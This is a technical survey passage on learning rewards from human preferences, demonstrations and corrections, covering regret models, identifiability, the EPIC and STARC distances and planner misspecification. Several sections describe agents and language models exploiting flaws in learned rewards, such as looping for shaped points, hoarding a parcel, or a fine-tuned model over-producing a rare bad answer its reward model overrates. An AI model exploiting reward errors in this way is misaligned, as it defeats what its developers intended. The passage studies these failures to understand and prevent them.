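Most reward learning assumes that people judge by partial return. If they actually judge by regret, training still finds step-by-step scores that fit their answers, but those scores are advantages. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyzes what happens when an engineer uses them as a reward.

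In the wait-or-grab task, the scores are 0 for waiting, −6 for grabbing and 0 for collecting. Their correlation with the true rewards of 0, 4 and 10 is only 0.11, although the judge made no systematic errors. An agent trained on the scores still waits. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so an agent can total at most 0, and only by taking the best action at every step. The scores are the true reward after potential shaping with V* as the potential. This shaping can make learning easier, because the agent no longer has to look ahead to see which action is best. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantages than with the true reward.

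The trouble comes from the zero point of the scores, which comparisons between segments of equal length can't determine. Adding the same number to every step changes none of these comparisons, so the best action could score 0 or 2 and fit the data equally well. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point per move. A step towards the desk has an advantage of 0, and a step away has an advantage of −2, because the robot then has to make up the lost ground. If the model's scores are all 1.5 points too high, one step back and one step forward together earn 1 point, and the robot can earn more by driving back and forth forever than by delivering the parcel. If the scores are too low, the robot may rush to end the task any way it can.

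Knox and colleagues compared two ways of using the learned scores in 1,080 simulated training runs. One agent treated the scores as rewards and planned ahead, while the other took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the team could predict which agent would do better from whether any loop had a positive total score and whether the right policy was to finish the task.

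The suggested remedy is to extend clips past the end of the task with steps in which nothing happens and the reward is 0. These steps give the model a reference point for zero. In the tests, they brought the best action's score closer to 0, but not all the way.

Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the zero-point problem, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which action scores highest. But it works badly if the judge followed partial return, because grabbing then scores 4 and waiting scores 0. Shifting the scores so that the best action in each state gets 0 fails for the same reason. So an engineer who doesn't know how people judged does better by treating the scores as rewards and fixing the zero point with the extra steps.

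The same paper applies this to language models. Developers commonly train a reward model on comparisons of single answers and then train the language model to maximise the score of each answer separately, even when the answer is part of a longer conversation. If the score is a reward, this training ignores how an answer affects the rest of the conversation. If people already accounted for that effect when comparing answers, the score is an advantage, and choosing the highest-scoring answer is correct.

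### Judging a learner by its own standards

Regret measures behaviour against the best policy, but a person teaching a beginner may have a lower standard. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square without crossing green ones. After each step, participants gave a score from −50 (a scolding and a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

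The dog's movements followed a script. In the first two rounds it either ran straight through the green squares, took a long way round or took the shortest clean route. In the third round every dog took the long way round. The first step of that round was therefore identical for all participants, but their average scores were not:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average score for the same step |
|---|---|
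| Through the green squares | 9.8 |
| The long way round | −18.3 |
| The shortest clean route | −10.8 |

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as the advantage under the learner's current policy. Suppose the delivery robot's routes have returns of 5 for going round the rug, 3 for following the wall and 1 for crossing the rug. Following the wall then has an advantage of +2 if the robot has always crossed the rug, but −2 if it has always gone round. Praise for a good action also fades as the learner adopts it, much as the learned reward fades when an engineer keeps collecting fresh corrections.

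The model explains the praise for the dog that improved, but not the second row, where the dog did the same as before. Repeating its behavior has an advantage of zero, but people punished it, perhaps because they also had the shortest route in mind.

When a judge compares two actions from the same state, the learner's usual standard cancels because it counts equally against both, but what the judge expects the learner to do next still matters. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the best policy in the regret model with the policy that the judge imagines the trained agent will follow. Suppose collecting the 10 points takes skill, and the judge expects the agent to succeed only 30 per cent of the time. The judge then values waiting at 3 points and prefers that the agent grab 4.

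Advice that accounts for the agent's abilities is also better, if the judge is right about them. In the paper's example, a car can reach its destination quickly along a cliff or slowly by a safer road. A judge who assumes perfect driving will recommend the cliff road, and an imperfect driver that learns from this may go over the edge. In simulations, training usually went best when the judge's beliefs were close to an ideal that reflects what the agent can learn to do. In a study with people, simple interventions that changed participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities also significantly changed their preferences.

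Judges can be wrong about the world as well as about the agent. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a judge wants a robot to reach a treasure and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. The judge therefore prefers clips in which the robot heads left. A program that knows the real layout and assumes the judge does too can explain this preference only by inferring a large reward at the left edge.

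Marklund and Van Roy propose that the program fit the *bootstrapped return*, G(σ) + V(s<sub>end</sub>), where V is the judge's own estimate of what will follow, accurate or not. The program learns the reward and V as two separate functions, so the false belief about the grid ends up in V. They prove that the learned reward then reflects what the judge wants, if the judge's preferences follow one consistent picture of the future and cover segments of every length. The method also works if the judge follows partial return, since V can then be zero everywhere. But the evidence consists of proofs and simulations, so we don't yet know how well the bootstrapped return describes people's judgments. *SP3O* (2026), which learns from comparisons of segments without a reward model, also takes a position between partial return and regret, on the grounds that people can extrapolate beyond a clip but don't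 meet all the assumptions of the regret model.

### The optimality gap

Metz and colleagues knew of this research and tried a version of regret before settling on the true return for their main experiment. They called it the *optimality gap*:

$$\Delta(\sigma) = V_e(s_{\text{start}}) - G(\sigma) - \gamma^H V_e(s_{\text{end}}),$$

where G(σ) is the segment's discounted return, H is its length and V<sub>e</sub> is an expert's estimate of the value of a state, averaged over the four experts. The smaller the gap, the higher the segment's rating. If the expert is optimal, the task has a fixed length and there is no discounting, the gap equals the expected regret.

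In the MuJoCo tasks, ranking segments by the gap gave almost the same results as ranking them by return. Running has no natural end, so the experts expected about as much future reward at the end of a segment as at the start, unless the body was about to fall. If an expert values both ends of a 50-step segment at 500 points and γ is 0.99, the end value is about 302 points after discounting, so the gap is about 198 minus the segment's return. Segments that return 130 and 90 then have gaps of 68 and 108, so they differ by 40 points on either measure. The team found that the gap could provide a stronger signal where rewards are rare, as in many Atari games, because most segments contain no reward.

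This near-agreement suggests that their results for comparisons in MuJoCo would have been similar if the simulated judge had followed regret. It also counts against shaping by the expert's value function as an explanation for the low correlations of rewards learned from demonstrations. If the value function barely changes over a segment, shaping barely changes the segment's return. Shaping could still distort the rewards for single steps, since the value may rise and fall within a stride.

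### What remains of the contrast with human judges

Comparisons lose one of their main advantages over corrections when the judge follows regret. A comparison can pair a cheetah running upright with one lying on its back, and a judge who follows partial return will strongly prefer the upright one. But if the cheetah on its back is doing everything it can to get up, both segments have zero regret, and a judge who follows regret has no preference. The comparison then gives no evidence that being upright is worth more, and neither do corrections from a single state. The people in the delivery game didn't follow regret closely enough to suggest that their comparisons would lose this information entirely.

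Judges still don't need an expert's skill. An expert who can't take the best of three options never demonstrates it, and a reward model trained on those demonstrations can rank it last. A judge who can't take that option either may still recognise it as the best when another agent takes it, and the comparison will count in its favour under either model of preference.

An engineer can also remove the judge's imagined policy from a comparison by showing two complete runs from the same starting point, because the judge then doesn't have to imagine what happens next. A complete demonstration still depends on the expert's policy, since a full run by a poor driver still shows poor driving.

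## Which differences from the true reward change behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, as Ng and Russell pointed out, because it makes all policies equally good, so an agent trained on it has no reason to act like the expert. In the wait-or-grab task, by contrast, the reward learned from a maximum-entropy expert has a correlation of 0.01 with the true reward, yet an agent trained on it waits for the 10 points instead of grabbing 4. An engineer therefore can't predict an agent's behaviour from how well a reward fits the data or how closely it matches the true reward at each step. The behaviour depends on which features of the true reward the data don't determine, and on what the engineer uses the learned reward for.

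### What data leave open and what a use can tolerate

Skalse and colleagues turn this into a test. Let f(R) be the feedback that people would give, in unlimited amounts, if the true reward were R. If the true reward is R*, training can end at any reward R′ with f(R′) = f(R*), because nothing in the data distinguishes the two. Let g(R) be whatever the engineer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient for that use if, for every R′,

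$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*).$$

Suppose the data show that an expert who never errs always waits. The true rewards are 0 for waiting, 4 for grabbing and 10 for collecting, but rewards of 0, 4 and 5 would lead to the same choice. An engineer who only wants an agent that acts well in this task can use either set. The difference matters if the engineer wants to know how high the reward for grabbing would have to be before grabbing became the better choice, because that threshold is 10 under the true rewards and 5 under the other set.

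The table lists what Skalse and colleagues prove about the main kinds of data. The errors in "noisy" comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal | Enough to find a best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| An expert who takes all the best actions and no others | Any change that keeps the same best actions | Yes |
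| A Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy expert | Potential shaping, and redistribution over next states | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Changes to steps that can't happen | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with an equal potential at every starting state, and changes to steps that no run can reach | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of segments | Positive scaling and, in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the step rewards and leaves zero at zero | Not always |

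### Experts who never err

The perfect expert leaves the most room. A new reward R′ explains the expert's choices whenever some function Ψ of the state satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality for the best actions and for no others. In other words, one can give every state any value at all, then choose rewards so that the best actions reach that value exactly and the rest fall short. If the starting state has a value of 1 and the state after waiting has a value of 100, then collecting must earn 100, waiting must earn −99, and grabbing can earn anything below 1. An agent trained on these rewards still waits.

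The zero reward fails this condition, because an expert with that reward who took all the best actions would sometimes grab. But the condition requires the expert to take every best action at least sometimes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the expert may never take some of them, the data don't even determine the set of best policies. It also proves that a perfect expert's choices don't in general determine how the other policies rank. That ranking matters when training stops short of the best policy, as it usually does.

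### Experts who err in a known way

A Boltzmann-rational expert reveals much more. The best action in each state has an advantage of zero, so an observer who knows the rationality coefficient can read every other advantage from the expert's action probabilities:

$$A^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\log \pi_E(a\mid s) - \max_{a'} \log \pi_E(a'\mid s)\Big].$$

These advantages are the true reward after potential shaping and some averaging, so they rank all policies correctly in the environment where the expert acted.

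This is consistent with the example of the robot with a low battery, even though a Boltzmann-rational expert's demonstrations led the learner to the wrong charger there. That expert goes east 55 per cent of the time and west 45 per cent, so the formula gives west an advantage of −0.2 over east, which is the true difference. The demonstrations contained the right answer, but the learner missed it because the pairwise loss scored whole runs by how common they were, while the formula compares actions within one state.

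Skalse and colleagues call this averaging "redistribution over next states". Suppose a robot that crosses a wet floor is equally likely to reach the desk, for a reward of 8, or to skid into a wall, for a reward of 2. The average is 5. It is also 5 if the desk gives 105 and the wall −95, or if the desk gives −95 and the wall 105. An agent that maximises expected return behaves identically under all three rewards, so no amount of data on its behaviour on this floor can distinguish them.

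### Comparisons with and without errors

Noisy comparisons of segments determine the reward of every possible step. If a judge compares grabbing 4 points with an empty segment, the log-odds of preferring the grab equal its reward, 4. The segments must differ in length, because adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length.

A judge who makes no errors gives less informative data, because the answers show the order of the rewards but not the size of the gaps between them. Comparing longer segments can narrow down the size of the gaps where the environment allows such segments. For example, if the judge prefers a single step to nine steps worth 1 point each, but prefers eleven of those steps to the single step, the single step is worth between 9 and 11 points. The last row of the table therefore depends on the environment.

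The missing sizes matter when outcomes depend on chance, such as when an agent chooses between a certain 9 points and an even chance of 10 or 0. One remedy is to ask people which gambles they prefer. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free preferences between gambles over complete runs determine the reward up to positive scaling and changes that don't affect the best policy.

These limits assume unlimited data. The advantage of noisy comparisons also depends on judges answering the same question many times and erring at exactly the assumed rates, and real judges may do neither.

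### Using the reward in a changed environment

Every "yes" in the table assumes that the agent acts in the environment where people gave the feedback. Suppose the wet floor dries a little and the robot now reaches the desk 60 per cent of the time. With the true rewards of 8 and 2, crossing is worth 5.6 on average. With rewards of 105 and −95 it is worth 25, and with −95 and 105 it is worth −15. All three pairs of rewards fit the expert's earlier behaviour equally well.

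Skalse and colleagues prove the general version. For any true reward and any change in the environment's *dynamics* (the probabilities of each next state), we can choose any expected values for the actions whose outcomes have changed. Some reward gives those actions the chosen values and is still indistinguishable from the true reward under the old dynamics. The result covers all data that could in principle be computed from a Q-function, including the choices of all three kinds of expert in the table.

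A smaller change in the dynamics doesn't help in the worst case. If the chance of reaching the desk rose only from 50 to 50.1 per cent, rewards of 10,005 and −9,995 would again make crossing look worth 25. A reward model with a penalty on large outputs would be very unlikely to learn such rewards, but the protection would then come from the penalty rather than the demonstrations.

The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward can depend only on the current state and the action, the desk and the wall can't have separate rewards, so no reward can be redistributed between them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that this restriction helps only if the true reward has that form. The restriction also doesn't remove the problem of shaping.

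The wait-or-grab task shows why. The learned rewards are 0.69 for waiting, −5.31 for grabbing and 0 for collecting, and they depend only on the state and action. Suppose someone removes the 10 points, so that waiting leads to an empty room where the only action earns nothing and has a learned reward of 0. The agent should now grab the 4 points. But the learned totals are still 0.69 for waiting and −5.31 for grabbing, a gap that includes the value of the removed points. The agent therefore waits and gets nothing.

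Potential shaping in its original form would still leave the optimal policy unchanged after this change, because the added term depends on the state the agent actually enters. The learned reward fails because it has the old next state built in. Fu and colleagues found the same weakness in their small random environments.

Shaping that leaves behaviour unchanged under one discount factor can also change it under another. Suppose shaping gives a potential of 100 to a state where the agent can stay forever, and 0 to the state it comes from. With γ at 0.9, entering adds 90 points and every later step there subtracts 10. Those later losses have a discounted total of 90, so the shaping cancels out. If an agent with γ at 0.8 receives the same shaping rewards, the later losses total only 40, and entering the state gives a net gain of 50.

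Guarantees for a new environment therefore need extra conditions. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the loss from a transferred reward by a constant times the error in the values computed from that reward. The constant grows with the planning horizon and when the data poorly cover the states that the best new policy would visit.

### Distances that ignore harmless changes

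Correlation compares two rewards one step at a time, so it penalises shaping even when shaping affects no decision. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC that removes the shaping first. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s by a random action to a random next state. EPIC replaces each reward with

$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \text{constant}.$$

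If shaping raises the potential of a state s, it lowers both m(s) and the rewards for leaving s by the same amount, so the changes cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the corrected rewards and calculates the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for exact opposites.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also use the environment's dynamics. One version of their method replaces each reward with

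$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V_\pi(S') - V_\pi(s)\big],$$

where π is any fixed policy, such as a random one. This is the advantage under π. The method then scales both sets of numbers to the same size and measures the distance between them.

The table shows the two corrections applied to the wait-or-grab task. Averages in the formulas are taken over random choices, and EPIC's constant is omitted because it doesn't affect the correlation.

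| Step | True reward | Learned reward | True, EPIC form | Learned, EPIC form | True, STARC form | Learned, STARC form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0.69 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grab | 4 | −5.31 | 2 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Collect | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the learned and true rewards is 0.01 in raw form, 0.72 in the EPIC form and 1 in the STARC form. The STARC distance between them is therefore 0, so the low raw correlation does not reflect a difference that changes behaviour in this environment.

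The EPIC distance is still 0.37. It does not depend on where waiting leads, so it includes a difference that would matter if waiting led somewhere else, such as to the empty room. Which result is more useful depends on whether the agent will stay in the environment where the engineer learned the reward.

A harmful change can also leave the raw correlation unchanged. Subtracting 7 points from every learned reward keeps the correlation at 0.01, but the agent now grabs, because grabbing gets −12.31 while waiting and collecting total −13.31. The learned STARC form becomes −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which after scaling is the exact opposite of the true form.

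So the low correlations that Metz and colleagues reported for demonstrations and corrections don't by themselves show that the rewards learned from them were bad. Computing a distance of this kind on the same reward models would separate the differences that don't change behaviour from those that do.

### What the distances guarantee

A policy's *regret* is how much expected true return it loses compared with a better policy. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that STARC distances between the learned and true rewards bound the worst regret from above and below. If the distance is small, moving to any policy that the learned reward ranks higher can lose only a small share of the range between the best and worst true returns, and if it is large, some such move loses a large share. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

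EPIC gives only an upper bound on the regret, but the bound holds under any dynamics as long as the measured steps cover the steps the policies take. Gleave and colleagues show how this differs from watching an agent, using two rewards for a small grid, one of which has a cliff. If moves always succeed, both rewards have the same best policy, so a test run couldn't distinguish them. If the agent sometimes slips, the best route under the cliff reward keeps away from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

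Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in environments with 32 states. The correlation with actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the matching version of STARC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on steps unlike their training data. It proposes an intermediate method, whose correlation with regret was 0.782.

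STARC distances are harder to compute accurately in larger environments, because the program has to estimate the values from samples. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the correct distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, with the shaped copy closest to the true reward and the negated reward farthest away at 1.71. The estimates are therefore better for ranking reward models than for certifying one as safe.

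### Rewards that work only during training

Gleave and colleagues applied EPIC to rewards learned in a maze where a point has to get round a wall to a goal. They trained one reward model on the true reward of individual steps, one on comparisons, and two on demonstrations with AIRL, the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues. They then trained policies from scratch on each reward, in the same maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

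| Source of the reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return of the policy trained alongside the reward | Return of a new policy, same maze | Return of a new policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Labels on steps | 0.04 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.07 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Demonstrations, reward depends on the state | 0.57 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
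| Demonstrations, reward also depends on the action | 0.78 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did about as well as one trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the finished rewards failed, even in the same maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that those rewards were reasonable for the steps the original policy took but wrong elsewhere. This would be expected if an adversarial reward mainly describes the remaining difference between the learner and the expert.

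Harmless shaping can't explain these failures, since it doesn't affect EPIC and the new policies scored poorly on the true reward. But the evidence comes from one simple maze and one family of methods, which trained more slowly and less stably than the alternatives. It shows that a reward learned from demonstrations can fail when reused, but not how often this happens.

### Small average errors in the wrong place

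A reward that matches the true one almost everywhere can still lead to a terrible policy. Gleave and colleagues built a reward for a maze that equals the true reward except near a distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. An agent trained on this reward got a return of −30.4. Random behaviour and the expert both rarely visit that spot, so the EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.02 measured on random behaviour and close to zero on expert behaviour. The distance rose to 0.40 on a mixture of the two, which reached the spot more often.

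Their bound makes the condition explicit. For the best policies π* and π̂ under the true and learned rewards,

$$G(\pi^*) - G(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}},$$

where G is the expected true return and ‖R‖<sub>2</sub> measures the size of the true reward. K has to be at least as large as the greatest ratio between how often either policy takes a step at any given time and how often that step occurs in the data used for the measurement. If the trained agent is certain to take a step that makes up one in 10,000 of those data, K is at least 10,000, and a small distance guarantees very little.

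Training makes such ratios likely, because it moves the agent towards whatever the reward model overrates. Developers of language models usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model π<sub>ref</sub>. With a penalty weight of λ, the best policy is then

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose the original model gives some bad answer once in 10,000 tries, and the reward model overrates that answer by 10 points but correctly scores everything else at 0. The average error over the original model's answers is 0.001 points. With λ = 1, training multiplies the relative weight of the bad answer by about 22,000, so the new model gives it 69 per cent of the time. The penalty limits how far the new model drifts from the original, but an engineer who checked only the average error would not have predicted this change.

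*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues on these grounds that a reward model should be judged by the value of the policy it produces, not by its prediction error on the original answers. Its regret bounds assume that rewards have an upper limit, which excludes the most extreme cases.

Demonstrations are especially prone to this problem because they come from states that a good expert visits, and a good expert avoids most of the states where a reward model's mistakes would matter. The random runs in Metz and colleagues' pairs cover other states, but only those that an agent reaches by chance.

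### Rewarding the means to an end

An expert's estimates of future reward do not change which behaviour is optimal if they are added to the reward as potential shaping, which adds the value of the state the agent enters and subtracts the value of the state it leaves. Without the subtraction, the agent can collect the value of a promising state repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that optimising such a reward can lead to very poor performance under the true reward.

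Their example has three states and can be described as a delivery robot. The robot waits for a parcel, which has a 1 per cent chance of arriving at each step. It loses 1 point for each step it carries the parcel. Delivering the parcel earns 103 points and sends the robot back to waiting. A robot that delivers promptly takes 102 steps per parcel on average and earns a net 102 points, or 1 point per step. The worst it can do is carry a parcel forever, which loses 1 point per step.

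Carrying a parcel has a low reward but a high value, because delivery is one step away. If waiting has a value of 0, carrying has a value of 100. Suppose the learned reward is 97 per cent true reward and 3 per cent value. Under this learned reward, holding on to the parcel earns 2.03 points per step, while delivering promptly earns 1.03. A robot trained on it therefore never delivers anything, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward.

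Marklund and colleagues prove that in this kind of environment any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, has this effect if deliveries are valuable enough and parcels rare enough. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the agent can't often return to the most rewarding states and can linger in valuable states whose own reward is below average.

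Ordinary reward learning can mix value into the learned reward. Suppose a judge compares two one-step clips that start from the same state, and considers what will happen afterwards. The judge's preference then depends on the values of the two next states. If an engineer assumes that the judge counted only the rewards in each clip, and trains a reward model that scores states, the model will learn the value function, up to a constant. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

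Corrections to single steps have the same form, since the original step and its correction start in the same state and the expert chooses by looking ahead. Both share the starting state's value, so nothing in the data makes the model subtract it. Marklund and colleagues analyse only comparisons, but their argument may also apply to short corrections, which could turn a harmless shaped reward into a harmful one if the reward model scores states alone.

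### Accurate rewards that train slowly

Two rewards with the same best policy can differ in how quickly an agent learns that policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* for language models that learn by policy gradient, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step towards higher reward.

A reward model's *accuracy* is the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. Its *reward variance* is how widely its scores differ among the answers that the language model is likely to give. Suppose the language model gives two answers equally often, and the first is better. Scores of 1 and 0 have a variance of 0.25, while scores of 0.51 and 0.49 have a variance of 0.0001. Both pairs of scores rank the answers correctly, but the second pair barely distinguishes them.

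Their main theorem shows that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

In the example, the lower limit on training time is about 14 times as high with the second set of scores. Multiplying all the scores by 50 would fix this case, but it wouldn't help if the reward model had already used most of its range on answers that the language model almost never gives.

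Two further results apply to a simplified language model in which every answer has its own adjustable score. First, training with a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can take arbitrarily long to improve the true reward, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can improve it quickly if that model gives a high enough reward to one good answer. Second, a reward model that works well for one starting policy can be almost useless for another, because the second policy rarely gives the answers that the reward model scores differently from one another. The proofs assume exact gradients and very small training steps.

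Razin and colleagues tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data, and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but the true reward rose much more slowly with it than with less accurate models. Across the six models, the increase in true reward after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to including the sixth model, which was designed to be accurate but to produce slow improvement.

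Early in training, some learned rewards worked better than the true reward, but this advantage doesn't last. With longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall as the language model starts to exploit errors in the learned one. High variance also doesn't help without accuracy. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains by its own scores, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match.

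A reward model trained to tell expert behaviour from random behaviour could have low variance, because little in its training separates one sensible movement from another. An agent that already moves sensibly would then get nearly equal scores for everything it tries. Razin and colleagues didn't test rewards learned from demonstrations, so this is a guess.

How much the size of the gaps between scores matters also depends on the method that uses the reward. If a program draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is then always the best choice.

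## Errors in the assumed model of the expert

Suppose the owner of the delivery robot drives it along the wall for a return of 3, when the route round the rug would have returned 5. An engineer who assumes the owner drives perfectly will conclude that the owner wants the robot to stay near the wall, while one who assumes the owner drives badly may conclude that the owner was aiming for the route round the rug and missed it. A wrong assumption can therefore make the engineer confident in a false conclusion about the reward, though even a correct one leaves some features of the reward undetermined, such as potential shaping.

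### One policy, many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by two unknowns: a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into a policy and includes all of the person's skills and biases. An observer who knows the person's policy π perfectly still knows only that p(R) = π. Every reward meets this condition with some planner, such as one that produces π whatever the reward is. More observation therefore doesn't determine which reward is the person's.

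The table gives five explanations for someone who waits for 10 points instead of grabbing 4.

| Planner | Reward for waiting, grabbing and collecting | What an agent that maximises this reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the total | 0, 4, 10 | Waits |
| Ignores the reward and always waits | 0, 0, 0 | Anything |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1, 0, 1 | Waits |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0, −1 | Grabs |
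| Minimises the total | 0, −4, −10 | Grabs |

All five explanations fit the behaviour perfectly, so the observer can't rule out that the person wanted the opposite of what they got. The resulting loss could be large. Whatever policy a machine follows, there is some reward under which it loses at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of freedom by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given description. A planner and a reward together determine the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The pairs in the three middle rows of the table can be written as the policy plus a few extra lines of code, so their programs are close to this minimum length. The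 program for the last row differs from the program for the first only by two added minus signs, one in the reward and one in the planner. A preference for short programs therefore gives little protection against learning a reward with the wrong sign.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is written as the single symbol 0. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is well above the minimum length, because it has to specify how far people go wrong in each situation. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanations in the middle rows don't need this detail, because they treat the person as never making a mistake or as always making the worst choice.

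### Can simplicity be enough after all?

The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A sensible explanation can be very long without being longer than the policy it explains. If people's behaviour comes from pursuing goals imperfectly, the shortest program for it may consist of those goals and imperfections. The explanations in the middle rows would then have to include that program plus a few extra lines, so the sensible explanation would be simpler.

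If this were so, a short program could in principle work out people's biases from their behaviour. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a way to do this without finding one, but their failure is only weak evidence that no such program exists, because a short program can still be far too slow to run. The reward with the wrong sign is harder to dismiss. It takes a few more symbols to write than the right one, but how much those symbols matter depends on the programming language.

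Another objection is that the argument would also undermine physics. A physicist could put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and leave the laws empty, yet physicists still trust simple laws. One difference is that the engineer discards the planner and trains a machine on the reward alone, whereas the five pairs of planner and reward in the table predict the person's behaviour equally well only when both parts are used together.

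People also talk about their goals. An owner who says "I meant to go round the rug" gives evidence about which part of the behaviour was a mistake. But speech is behaviour too, and using it as evidence requires assuming that people report their aims honestly and accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that assumptions like this, which they call *normative assumptions*, can solve the problem. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and where others go wrong. The argument therefore doesn't rule out learning rewards from behaviour, but some assumption about the planner has to come from outside the data.

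### How much error a model can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study the cost of assuming the wrong planner. Let f be the assumed planner, g the person's actual planner and R* the true reward. The learner looks for a reward R̂ that would produce the observed behaviour under f:

$$f(\hat R) = g(R^*).$$

The assumed planner f is *ε-robust* to the actual planner g if every such R̂ is within a distance ε of R*, whatever R* is. The full definition adds technical conditions, such as requiring that f can explain every policy that g produces. The distance is a version of STARC that reaches its maximum of 1 when two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Most pairs of unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

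For the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models, Skalse and Abate prove that f is robust to a person's behavior exactly when f would predict that behavior for a reward at most ε away from the person's own. An owner who steers as if the penalty for mud were 6.1 points instead of 6 would cause little error in the learned reward.

A wrong rationality coefficient does no harm in this framework. If the assumed β is twice the real one, every advantage the engineer infers from unlimited data is half as large, but the ranking of policies stays the same.

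Errors in the discount factor are much more serious. Potential shaping does not affect the models of perfect, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy experts. Skalse and Abate prove that no model with this property is ε-robust to any error in the discount factor, however small, for any ε below 0.5. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

Suppose an expert can go straight to a desk for 5 points or detour through a side room for 0 points, and goes straight. The expert's discount factor is 0.95, but the engineer assumes 0.94. The engineer could then infer a reward of −940 for entering the side room and +1,000 for going on to the desk. This fits the expert's behaviour under the assumed discount factor, because the detour is worth −940 + 0.94 × 1,000 = 0 points, which is less than 5. With the correct discount factor, the detour is worth −940 + 0.95 ×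 1,000 = 10 points, so an agent that maximises the inferred reward takes the detour.

The same holds for errors in the assumed dynamics. Rewards with the same average under one set of probabilities can have different averages under another, as in the example of the wet floor. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, two rewards lead to identical behaviour on a slippery grid but favour opposite directions on a dry one.

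Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed policy, which are unavoidable when an engineer estimates it from a limited number of demonstrations. They prove that if a model is continuous, meaning that small changes in the reward lead to small changes in the policy, a small error in the policy can still lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For example, if one of two options is 0.01 points better, a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 picks it 50.25 per cent of the time and the worse option 49.75 per cent of the time. A few hundred observations can't reliably show which option the expert prefers, so the engineer may rank them in the wrong order. Requiring the rewards to be large doesn't help, because shaping can add large amounts that don't change the expert's policy.

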